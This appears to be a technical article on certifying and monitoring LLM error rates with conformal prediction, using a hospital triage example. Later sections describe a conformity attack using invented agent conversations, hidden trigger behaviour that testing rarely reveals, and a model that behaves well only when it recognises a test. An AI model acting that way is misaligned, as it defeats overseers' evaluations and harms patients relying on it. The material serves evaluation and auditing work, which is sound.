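| Content moderation (5 categories) | 80% | 100% | 91% |
| Content moderation (5 categories) | 90% | 97% | 85% |

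Without abstaining, 83% of the tool calls and 89% of the proposed blocks were correct. The moderation classifier therefore had to remove only a few doubtful cases to reach 90% precision. The tool-calling system had to remove more, but its base accuracy doesn't explain why it let only 17% of calls through. With unlimited calibration data, a score that ranked every correct call above every wrong one would let about 92% through at the same precision. Most of the loss must come from imperfect scores and the small sample of 753 records, compared with 8,000 for moderation.

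The averages cover ten random splits of the data and count a split with no certificate as 0%, so a single calibration may give a figure other than 17%. The study used one fixed version of each system. Its tool calls were single requests, so the results don't show how often an agent could complete a task that needs many calls.

The 97% in the moderation result doesn't account for toxic comments that the classifier missed, because the population contained only comments it had already marked as toxic. A block also counted as correct even if the classifier gave the wrong reason for it. The data came from a pool in which 48% of comments were toxic. On a site where toxic comments are rare, precision would be lower if the classifier flagged the same share of harmless comments.

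### Figures to publish beside the limit

A system that always abstains meets any limit on error, and a developer can come close to this by having the system answer only the easiest requests. A statement that "at most 10% of returned answers are wrong" should therefore include the share of requests answered.

The published figures also need to cover each important group. The hospital's threshold of 18 might give these results on the calibration messages:

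| Patients | Messages | Share answered | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 800 | 68% (540) | 5% (27) |
| Children | 200 | 30% (60) | 23% (14) |
| All | 1,000 | 60% (600) | 7% (41) |

The overall certificate is valid, but the system answers less than a third of the messages about children and gets nearly a quarter of those answers wrong. If the hospital had planned a separate certificate for each group, the test for children would have allowed at most one error in 60 answers. The system would have failed that test at this threshold, and it would have sent all messages about children to clinicians unless it passed at a stricter threshold.

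Counts matter as well as percentages, because 1 error in 20 answers is much weaker evidence about the true error rate than 50 in 1,000. The error rates in this table are observed rates, not certified limits. The hospital used the same messages to choose the threshold, so certifying a limit for adults requires either a fresh sample or a separate test for each group, planned in advance.

Anyone who selects again from the returned answers needs a new guarantee. If staff act only on the returned messages that the model marked "emergency", the errors may be concentrated among those messages, as they were among the drugs in Candès's example. The hospital can prevent this by making "returned and marked emergency" one of its groups before calibration and publishing that group's figures too.

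## Noticing when a guarantee no longer holds

The hospital's certificate covers one frozen system and one stream of messages, and both can change without anyone at the hospital noticing. The messages change when a new clinic joins or flu season brings different symptoms. The system changes when staff edit the prompt or connect the model to a new tool, or when the provider replaces the model behind the interface. The system can also change its own inputs. If patients learn that the words "chest pain" get a faster reply, some will start using them for milder complaints.

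Provider-side changes are common enough to plan for. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions three times in 2025. That year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected them. At the worst point, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

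### Reweighting when only the inputs change

Suppose the hospital's diagnosis sets cover 95% of adults and 70% of children, as in the first section. A children's clinic then joins the hospital, raising the share of patients who are children from a fifth to half. Overall coverage falls from 90% to 82.5%, although the system handles each patient as before.

Statisticians call this covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer to a given input does not. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it by weighting each calibration example by its density ratio, which is how much more common such inputs are in use than in the calibration data. Here each child gets a weight of 50/20 = 2.5 and each adult gets 50/80 = 0.625. The new threshold is the smallest score *q* for which

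(weight of calibration examples scoring *q* or less) / (weight of all calibration examples + weight of the new case) ≥ 1 − α.

This is ordinary split conformal prediction if all the weights are equal. Using the true density ratios as weights restores average coverage of at least 90% over the new mix of patients. *JAWS* (2022) also requires that every kind of input met in use be possible in the calibration data. For example, a hospital that calibrated only on adults can't reweight its data to account for children, because the data includes none.

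The price is a smaller effective sample, which makes coverage vary more from one calibration set to the next, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains. A common rule of thumb for the effective size is

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The 1,000 calibration examples, from 800 adults and 200 children, now have an effective sample size of about 640. If only the new clinic's patients were left, the effective sample size would be 200.

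The hospital knows its patients' ages, but not the density ratio for the text of their messages. It could train a classifier to distinguish old messages from new ones and convert the classifier's probabilities into weights. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this isn't feasible on raw text, because prompts can differ in too many ways. A message unlike anything in the calibration data may also get such a large weight that its prediction set has to include every answer.

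Their method converts each prompt into 384 numbers that place prompts with similar meanings close together, and estimates the weights from those numbers. It also replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration example, so that one strange prompt can't force the set to include every answer. They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. The new method raised median coverage for every model but made the sets modestly larger.

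The method needs a batch of new prompts but no new labels. Its guarantee is weaker than 90% because the theorem subtracts an amount that nobody can compute without labels. Lin and colleagues argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, since coverage rose most where it had been lowest. But raising the threshold by the same amount for every pair might well produce a similar pattern, because coverage that is already high has little room to rise.

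### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage for any kind of shift, including a change of model. Their method uses weights between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

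Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the data would change if we swapped calibration example *i* with the new case. It is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

Suppose the hospital has 100 calibration examples from each of the past 12 months, and dᵢ grows by one percentage point for each month of an example's age. With equal weights, the average distance is 6.5 points, so a 90% target gives a guarantee of about 83.5%. If the hospital halves the weight for each extra month of age, the guarantee rises to 88%, but the effective sample size falls from 1,200 to about 300.

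This explains why recent examples should get more weight, but the bound can't be used to compute a certificate, because the distances depend on the correct answers to new messages, which the hospital doesn't have.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

If clinicians keep supplying the right answers, the system can correct itself without anyone knowing what changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the working error level αₜ move after every labelled case:

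αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The error errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value in the paper's experiments, a miss lowers the working level by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each set that contains the right answer raises the working level by 0.05 percentage points.

For any sequence of cases, however the data drift, the share of misses after *T* steps differs from α by at most

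(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof first shows that the working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below 0, the system returns every answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If the level goes above 1, the system returns nothing, so it misses and the level falls. The level's net change is γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so that difference can't grow without limit.

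For 1,000 steps starting at α₁ = 10%, the bound is 0.905/5, or 18.1 percentage points, which allows a miss rate of up to 28.1%. The bound is this loose because it also covers errors in the other direction, where sets are too large, which are much less of a problem. Applying the same argument only to excess misses gives (α₁ + γ)/(Tγ), or 2.1 points, so at most 12.1% of the 1,000 sets can miss.

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row would lower the working level from 10% to below zero, and the clinician would see the full list of diagnoses for the next several patients.

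Gibbs and Candès tested the method on ranges for the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four, which they chose because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed level lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage strayed from 90% only about as much as would be expected from chance alone. The adaptive method also did well on the other eight stocks.

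*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it concerns only the average over the stream. A system that gave nine patients in ten a list of every possible diagnosis and the tenth an empty list would satisfy it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter stretches even when the size of the shift is unknown, but deriving a statement about coverage from that bound requires also assuming that coverage changes smoothly with the working level.

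The method also needs a label for every step. If clinicians label 20 random messages a day, 1,000 steps take 50 days, and the bound covers only the labelled messages. If they label only messages that drew complaints, the bound gives no information about the rest.

### Why unlabelled messages are not enough

Unlabelled messages are plentiful, but no number of them can replace new labels if the hospital wants 90% coverage for each diagnosis separately and knows nothing about how the old and new data are related. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this.

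Suppose messages about dizziness become common. The cause might be an inner ear infection or low blood pressure from a new medicine. The hospital would see the same messages in both cases, so a rule that uses no new labels would return the same sets. To be safe in both cases, the rule has to list low blood pressure for many dizzy patients even if an ear infection is the cause. With more unlabelled messages, the hospital could describe the dizziness better, but it still couldn't tell which diagnosis is right.

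Overall coverage can hide the resulting failures. Han and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on clip art of 65 kinds of object and used it on photographs. Its prediction sets included the correct label for 98% of the photographs overall but only 19% of those in the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class, still using clip art, raised the worst class to 86% and doubled the average set size. When a system for recognising human actions was moved to a different dataset, coverage was about 50% with either method and close to zero for the worst action, and there was no way to tell from the original data which outcome to expect.

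Their remedy is to label examples from the new environment. With *K* classes and a permitted chance δ that any class falls short, each class needs at least

ln(2K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

labels before its threshold can exclude anything. For 60 classes, α = 10% and δ = 5%, that is 74 labels per class. At this minimum, the threshold is the highest of the 74 scores. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration on the same new data, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as large. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

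The hospital would need at least 64 labels for each of its 20 diagnoses, or 1,280 in total. If a diagnosis accounts for 1% of patients, clinicians would have to go through about 6,400 random cases to find 64 patients who have it. A single guarantee for all patients needs far fewer labels, but it allows failures like the one in the clip-art experiment.

### Testing whether the interface still serves the same model

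A change of model is easier to detect than a change in the right answers, because the hospital can query the model at any time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change of model as a comparison of two samples. The null hypothesis is that the interface and a reference produce the same distribution of outputs for a chosen set of prompts. For an open model, the tester can run the published weights as the reference. For a closed model, the tester can use outputs saved from the same interface on the day of certification.

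The test measures the similarity of two outputs by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If S(A, B) is the average similarity between outputs from A and outputs from B for the same prompt, the statistic is

S(reference, reference) + S(interface, interface) − 2S(reference, interface).

The statistic is close to zero if outputs from the two sources resemble each other as much as outputs from a single source do. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the outputs between the two samples many times and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the original. As in the test for leaked benchmarks, shuffling controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size.

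With 25 prompts and about ten outputs per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77% for detecting models with lower-precision weights or a hidden watermark in their text. It almost always detected a completely different model, but its power was only about 75% for some closely related models within the Llama family. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial interfaces to four of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

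A flagged difference doesn't mean that the model got worse. On programming problems, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the change in accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one provider's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs from the official versions on two benchmarks. A pass doesn't prove that nothing changed, either. The paper warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the service is faithful to the official model. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by avoiding detectable query patterns, but its method needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison.

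Running such a test every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that token probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of further training, at much lower cost. However, only 23% of the interfaces reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues get similar sensitivity from text alone. At the lowest temperature, the setting that makes a model choose its most probable token, most prompts produce the same first token every time. A few prompts leave two tokens almost exactly tied, so the first token varies, and even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. The tester finds these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each and later checks whether the same tokens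 still appear.

A test that raises an alarm whenever a token goes missing will often be wrong if it uses only a few later draws. When two tokens are exactly tied, three draws will all give the same one 25% of the time, while ten draws will do so only 0.2% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues instead drew three answers to each of five prompts, averaged the differences, and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found lasting changes at 8 of the 53 interfaces they monitored over 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. At the prices they paid, hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per interface per year. The method doesn't work everywhere, since they found suitable prompts on only 78% of 131 interfaces.

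### When other agents enter the conversation

A model can pass all of these tests and still lose its guarantee if the text around the question changes. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets for four open models that answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then repeated the questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%, but it rose to about 94% when the other agents disagreed with one another or were all correct.

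The average hides a larger drop in coverage on some questions. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and examined the 10% of questions where it was just confident enough for the sets to include the right answer. Coverage of those questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, while overall coverage was 75.7%. An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the answers, by choosing those on which the system reports the least confidence. Attacking the least confident 10% cut coverage of those questions from 92% to 52% but reduced overall coverage only from 90% to 86%, a drop that a monitoring team might easily dismiss.

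Smaller sets can be dangerous here because, under one published rule, a system acts alone when its set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a person. When the false conversation changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested.

A stricter coverage target helps only by making the sets less informative. With a 95% target, coverage fell to about 86%. Coverage held with a 99% target, but the sets excluded almost nothing.

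Reweighting can't repair this, because each question is as common in use as in calibration, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. The hospital could instead treat the conversation as part of the input, but the calibration data contain no such conversations to give extra weight to. Even if the hospital collected some, an attacker could write a different conversation after seeing its estimate, so there is no fixed distribution from which to compute the weights.

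Including the false conversations in calibration restored overall coverage to 90.0% and raised coverage on the vulnerable questions to 83.9%. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without pressure. This fix also requires knowing in advance what the pressure will look like.

Hu and Su used invented conversations and did not attack a deployed system. Results also varied widely between models. With its own threshold, Gemma-9B kept 90% overall coverage, while Qwen-7B fell to 61%. A team can rank candidate models by showing them unanimous wrong answers and counting how often they switch answers. If the chosen model will receive other agents' messages in use, calibration should include such messages too.

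### A monitoring routine

For every message, the hospital should log the model version, prompt, decoding settings and tools, along with the score and whether the system answered. It should also log the patient's age group, language and clinic, and any text from other agents or documents that the model read. Without that text, the log would not show a failure like the one Hu and Su found. To check whether the model itself has changed, the hospital can send it a fixed set of probe prompts every day. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate will give three or four false alarms a year, so the hospital should repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

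Labels are the expensive part. Suppose clinicians label 200 randomly chosen returned answers each month, and the certified limit is a 10% error rate:

| Errors among 200 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | The month's sample supports a new certificate at 95% confidence |
| 13 to 27 | The sample neither renews the certificate nor refutes it |
| 28 or more | The error rate has probably risen above 10% |

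If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the alarm goes off in about 4% of months. If the rate rises to 15%, the alarm has about a 68% chance of going off in the first month, and at 20% it almost always does. Over a year at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm is around 40%. An e-process prevents false alarms from building up this way and lets the hospital check after every label.

Clinicians already handle the messages on which the system abstains, so labeling them takes no extra work. These labels can't replace labels on returned answers, because the system abstains when its confidence is lowest. Children and other small groups need additional labels, on messages drawn at random within each group, or their failures won't be visible in the overall average.

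The hospital should recalibrate before it uses any new prompt, tool or model version, and as soon as it confirms a change in the probe answers or sees an error alarm. Until it has finished, clinicians should sort the messages themselves. If only the mix of patients has changed, and in a way the hospital can measure, it can use reweighting instead until new labels arrive.

A new model doesn't always require new labels. The right urgency for an old message is the same whichever model sorts it, so the hospital can run its 1,000 labelled messages through the new model and choose the threshold again. This works only if the old messages still resemble current ones and the provider hasn't trained the new model on them. Recalibrating for long answers takes more work, because a new model makes new claims and someone has to check them.

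## What output-only testing cannot establish

A hospital that renews its certificate every month still can't guarantee that the model will be right about a particular patient. It also can't rule out failures on a kind of message that rarely appears in its tests, or detect a model that behaves well only while someone is checking. Running the tests more carefully wouldn't remove these limits, because they come from what the tests can observe.

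### A guarantee for every single input

No distribution-free method can usefully guarantee coverage for every individual input (see the first section). Vovk (2012) proves this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* by adapting a lemma of Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method guarantees that, for any data distribution and almost any input, its prediction set contains the right answer with at least 90% probability. If inputs vary continuously, the method must then include each possible answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. With 20 diagnoses, the sets hold at least 18 on average, as many as the hospital would get by scoring diagnoses at random. If the answer is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the set is infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

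The proof compares two hypothetical worlds. In the first, the right diagnosis for a particular message about a swollen toe is a broken toe. The second is identical except that gout is the right diagnosis for this message and for a tiny neighbourhood of messages around it. If one message in a million falls in that neighbourhood, 1,000 calibration examples have at most a 0.1% chance of including any message from it. The method therefore almost always receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same set of diagnoses. The set must include gout at least 90% of the time in the second world, so it must include gout at least 89.9% of the time in the first. Smaller neighbourhoods bring that figure arbitrarily close to 90%, and the same argument applies to every other diagnosis.

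The argument fails for inputs that recur. If 1% of patients fill in a form identically, 2,000 past forms will include about 20 of theirs, and Vovk points out that a method can calibrate on matching examples alone. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to free text either, because any particular message has some tiny probability of being sent again, but the same reasoning still works. If a message has probability *q*, a method with *n* calibration examples must include each diagnosis with probability at least 90% − *nq*. For a one-in-a-billion message and 1,000 examples, this minimum is 89.9999%.

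*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several similar results that rule out useful distribution-free statements about the mean or median outcome at a given input. The hospital therefore also can't put a useful limit on the chance that the model is wrong about one new, unlabelled message.

A team can avoid the impossibility by assuming more about the data, for example that the probabilities of the possible answers change smoothly with the input. Under that assumption, coverage usually reaches its target only as the sample grows without limit. The team can also label the input. If one standard question about chest pain matters enough, clinicians can settle the right answer, and the hospital can ask the model that question many times and bound the failure rate on it in the usual way.

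A "conditional" guarantee isn't always a guarantee for each input. The theorem that Ye and colleagues call "PAC conditional coverage" conditions on the calibration set but still averages over prompts. It also assumes that the distribution of scores is smooth.

### Every group above a minimum size

A weaker guarantee would apply to every group that makes up at least a share *s* of patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that even this is too demanding to be practical. One crude way to achieve it is to tighten the overall target. If the sets miss the right diagnosis for at most a share α*s* of all patients, no group of size *s* or larger can have a miss rate above α, even if every miss falls inside it. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 5% of patients, the hospital would need 99.5% coverage overall, which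 usually means very large sets.

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better when answers are numbers and no input repeats. The only improvement their bound allows comes from returning an empty set to some patients at random, which does not help those patients. The guarantee is difficult to achieve because it must hold for every group. As with the audits described earlier, if all inputs are distinct, the patients for whom the sets fail can themselves make up most of a group.

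Restricting the kinds of group makes the guarantee feasible. Barber and colleagues' method computes a threshold for each group in a chosen collection and, for a new patient, uses the highest threshold among the patient's groups. The guarantee holds for any collection, but the size of the prediction sets depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For groups of the form "everyone within a certain distance of this point", the VC dimension is one more than the number of features.

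If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where *n* is the number of examples, a guarantee for all exchangeable data is again no better than tightening the overall target. If the dimension is far below

s × n / (ln n)²,

the method does almost as well as if it knew each group's true threshold. Suppose the hospital describes each message with 384 numbers, as Lin and colleagues did, and wants coverage in every neighbourhood that contains at least 5% of messages. The VC dimension is 385, so the hospital has no useful method with 191 examples or fewer, and the favourable result needs well over 1.5 million. With only two features, such as age and temperature, the second figure drops to well over 4,000. Both figures ignore a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

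### Named groups and chosen mixes of patients

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from a different description of the impossible goal. Coverage equals 1 − α for every input exactly when

E[ f(X) × (C − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f,

where *X* is the input and *C* is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if not. A function *f* that is never negative acts as a reweighting, making some inputs count more and others less. Asking for coverage at every input therefore amounts to asking for it under every possible change in the mix of inputs. The team can choose a smaller class of functions instead:

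| Functions f in the class | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Constants only | The average over all patients |
| One for each named group, and their combinations | Each named group, and any mix of those groups |
| A finite list of chosen functions, and their combinations | Every change in the mix of patients that the list can describe |
| All functions | Every single input, which is impossible to achieve usefully |

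If the hospital names adults and children as its groups, its sets cover 90% of each. If a children's clinic then joins, the sets still cover 90% of all patients, whatever the new share of children, as long as the makeup of each group stays the same. Unlike the reweighting in the previous section, this doesn't require knowing the new mix. Vovk's version of split conformal prediction also gives group guarantees, but each patient must belong to only one group. Gibbs and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so a child who speaks Spanish can count towards both "children" and "Spanish speakers". Cherian and colleagues built their filter for long answers on this method.

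With *k* groups and *n* calibration examples, coverage in a group G lies between

1 − α and 1 − α + k / ((n + 1) × P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of patients. The lower limit always holds. The upper limit indicates whether the method could be wasting coverage on oversized sets. With ten groups and 999 examples, a group of 20% of patients gets between 90% and 95% coverage. For a group of 5%, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so it doesn't rule out sets that contain nearly everything. With 9,999 examples, that group's coverage is at most 92%. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a randomised version whose coverage is exactly 90% in every group.

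These figures are averages over calibration sets. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the error for the calibration set actually drawn, and its groups can depend on both the input and the right answer, such as "children with appendicitis". The bound is larger for rarer groups. With a million examples, 95% confidence and a 90% target, one term of the bound is still about 5 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of patients. Real errors may be much smaller, but a team can't use the bound to certify that.

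The team also has to know which groups or changes matter. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the right class of functions is typically unknown. Its experiments on digitally corrupted photographs and wildlife camera pictures used a very general class because the relevant one was hard to define for either dataset. Gibbs and colleagues can't guarantee exact coverage for classes that rich, but they can estimate the coverage their method achieves under each reweighting. For the hospital, naming ten groups that clinicians care about is more practical, although the guarantee doesn't help a patient whose risk comes from something nobody named.

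### Behaviour that tests almost never trigger

Suppose the hospital's model sorts messages correctly unless they contain text copied from a certain pharmacy app, and then always gets them wrong. In the archive used for testing, one message in 10,000 contains such text. The probability that *m* random messages include none is (1 − 1/10,000)^m. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the hospital needs

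m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956,

or about 30,000 messages. The first one turns up after 10,000 messages on average, but 10,000 messages give only a 63% chance of seeing any. If the app's text caused an error only half the time, the hospital would need about 60,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

Such a rare failure would matter little if it stayed rare in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) addresses triggers that are rare in tests but common in use. Its examples include a language model tested on few toxic prompts but used by people who write abusively, and a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads but owned by someone in a snowy region. Let ε be the trigger's probability in tests and *d* its probability in use, and let *L* be the difference in average loss between triggered and other inputs. For the hospital, *L* is 1, because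 the model is always wrong on triggered messages and always right on the rest.

To see how badly a test can go wrong, compare this model with a safe one that gives the same answers except on triggered messages. With probability (1 − ε)^m, the test contains no triggered message. The two models then produce identical results, so the team has to report the same estimated failure rate for both. Their true failure rates in use differ by dL, so the errors of that one estimate for the two models add up to at least dL. For at least one model, then, the expected error is at least (dL/2)(1 − ε)^m. Srivastava reaches the same conclusion by a longer route and with a smaller constant:

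expected error ≥ (dL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If the app becomes popular and its text appears in 5% of messages in use, the bounds are:

| Random test messages | Chance of missing the trigger | Srivastava's minimum error | Minimum error by the shorter argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 3,000 | 74% | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.06 points | 0.1 points |

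These are averages over possible test samples, and a particular test can mislead the hospital much more. A test of 3,000 messages has a 74% chance of finding no failures, which would let the hospital certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%. That bound would be correct for the archive, but the model would fail on 5% of messages in use.

### Searching for the trigger

Srivastava proves that choosing messages cleverly, which might otherwise help an auditor find the trigger sooner, can't help in the worst case, where the trigger is scattered over all possible inputs with no pattern. Every new message then has the same chance ε of setting it off, however the auditor picks it. But the resulting bound on the error is tiny, at most εL/4, or 0.0025 percentage points for the hospital, because such a trigger is on average just as rare in use as in tests.

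Real failures often have a pattern that an adaptive auditor can learn. Srivastava's examples are also easy to describe in advance, so a team could deliberately test abusive prompts or snowy roads. If the hospital suspects copied text and collects messages in which one in 100 comes from the pharmacy app, testing 299 of them gives a 95% chance of including at least one from the app. Such a sample helps find the failure but doesn't show how often it happens in actual use.

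No search of a model's outputs is certain to find hidden behaviour, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a model can contain behaviour that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

### What samples of real use add

Srivastava contrasts these limits with what an evaluator can establish using a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the trigger is active. He proves that a specified number of samples is then enough to estimate the failure rate in deployment. But this evaluator also gets samples from deployment, which the output-only evaluator lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of seeing inside the model.

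Deployment samples alone would solve the hospital's problem. If 5% of real messages contain the app's text, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. To estimate the failure rate in use to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, the probe's formula requires about 990,000 samples from deployment and as many from testing, even if the probe never errs. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead requires about 18,400 graded answers from deployment and no access to the model's internals. A probe could still be useful where nobody can grade answers from real use, because it needs grades only on the test samples.

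Even that advantage is doubtful as the paper presents it. The proof estimates the loss on triggered inputs from test samples but treats the estimate as if every sample contributed. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, only about 100 of the 990,000 test samples would be triggered. The correction for an imperfect probe is also wrong in general. For example, if the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is active, 10% of inputs are triggered, and the model fails on exactly those inputs, the corrected estimate of the failure rate on triggered inputs would average about 56% instead of 100%.

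The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof of the probe result still contains an abandoned calculation followed by a note that the theorem needs updating. This doesn't affect the bound for random testing, which the shorter argument also proves. However, that bound describes the worst possible model, and Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

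The certifying sample should come from real use as early as possible. Before relying on the model, the hospital can run it on live messages while clinicians still sort every message themselves. Their decisions supply the labels, and no patient depends on the model's answer. If the app's text is rare during this trial and spreads later, only continued sampling will reveal the problem.

### A model that behaves differently when tested

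The test itself can be the cue that changes a model's behaviour. The hospital might send 1,000 messages within an hour from a new account, all neatly formatted and with no follow-up questions. A model that recognises this pattern could sort those messages carefully and ordinary ones carelessly. Whatever sets off the careless behaviour never occurs in the test, so ε is 0 and the factor (1 − ε)^m equals 1 for any *m*. Srivastava's bound therefore stays at dL/4 however many test messages the hospital sends. Because the test sample and the messages in use are not exchangeable, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test.

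Srivastava cites earlier work suggesting that models can distinguish evaluation from deployment, but doesn't measure how often current models do so or whether it changes their answers. A model might recognise every test and behave the same anyway, in which case the certificate is still accurate. Asking the model whether it is being tested gives weak evidence, because a model that hides its behaviour could also hide that it recognises the test.

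The hospital can measure the effect on behaviour directly by sending the model 2,000 archived messages, a randomly chosen half in the format of its tests and the rest in the format of ordinary use. If the model missorts 12 of the test-format messages and 30 of the others, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the format made no difference. Random assignment rules out the explanation that one half was harder. However, the absence of a gap wouldn't prove that the model handles real patients' messages the way it handles tests, because it might recognise both halves as tests.

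A stronger remedy is to choose which answers to check only after the model has given them. Suppose the hospital logs all 10,000 answers from a month of ordinary use, then draws 1,000 at random for clinicians to grade. The model answered before the sample was drawn, so it couldn't have treated the sampled messages differently. The usual upper bound therefore holds for that month's answers, even if the model is deceptive.

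The guarantee covers only the answers in the log. A model that changes its behaviour on a certain date, or in a situation that hasn't yet arisen, would pass every check before then. To make a claim about next month, the hospital has to assume that next month's messages and answers will resemble this month's, and a deceptive model could violate that assumption.

### Providers that treat auditors differently

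The company that runs the model can also cheat. Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, describes this as a game in which the provider gives users the model that serves them best but changes its answers to the auditor's questions to look fair.

The hospital's daily probes can detect later changes, but they don't help against a provider that serves two models at once. In Godinot's thesis, the auditor does better by knowing something beyond the model's answers, such as the correct labels for a set of cases. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 40% of one group and 20% of another, and the auditor tests 500 applicants from each. To show equal rates by changing only the second group's results, the provider has to turn 100 rejections into acceptances. If those rejections were correct, the tool's accuracy on the auditor's labels falls by 10 points, which may be low enough to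 look suspicious. A provider that first changes answers that were already wrong is harder to catch.

The auditor can also ask what type of model the provider uses. Suppose the provider declares a type before the audit and may afterwards switch to any model of that type that gives the same answers on the audited cases. After 1,000 audited answers, the provider has little room to change a scoring rule with three weights, but a great deal if the model type is flexible enough to fit any answers. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 10,000 applicants and finds equal acceptance rates, the provider could switch to a flexible model that accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other among the remaining 9,000. With equal group sizes, the overall gap would be about 90 percentage points.

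A provider can leave this much room for manipulation with little loss of accuracy. Godinot compared the most accurate settings with the most manipulable ones for four families of models: perceptrons, linear models, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees. Across three datasets, choosing the most manipulable settings lowered test accuracy by less than 1% in every case except decision trees and linear models on the student performance dataset. These models are far smaller, so the figure doesn't apply directly to language models. But a large language model can fit far more patterns than any of them, so promising to use one would probably constrain a provider very little.

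Godinot notes that the auditor's task would be easiest if users could hand over their own exchanges with the system. This would extend the hospital's method of checking logged answers to many customers. The provider can't tailor its answers to an audit if it has already given them to users and can't predict which ones the auditor will choose. Privacy often prevents auditors from collecting such records, so they query the system themselves and lose this protection. Volunteers can't replace a random sample, because a provider could favor customers who are likely to cooperate. A hospital can grade its own logs without anyone's permission, but its result covers only the answers that hospital received.

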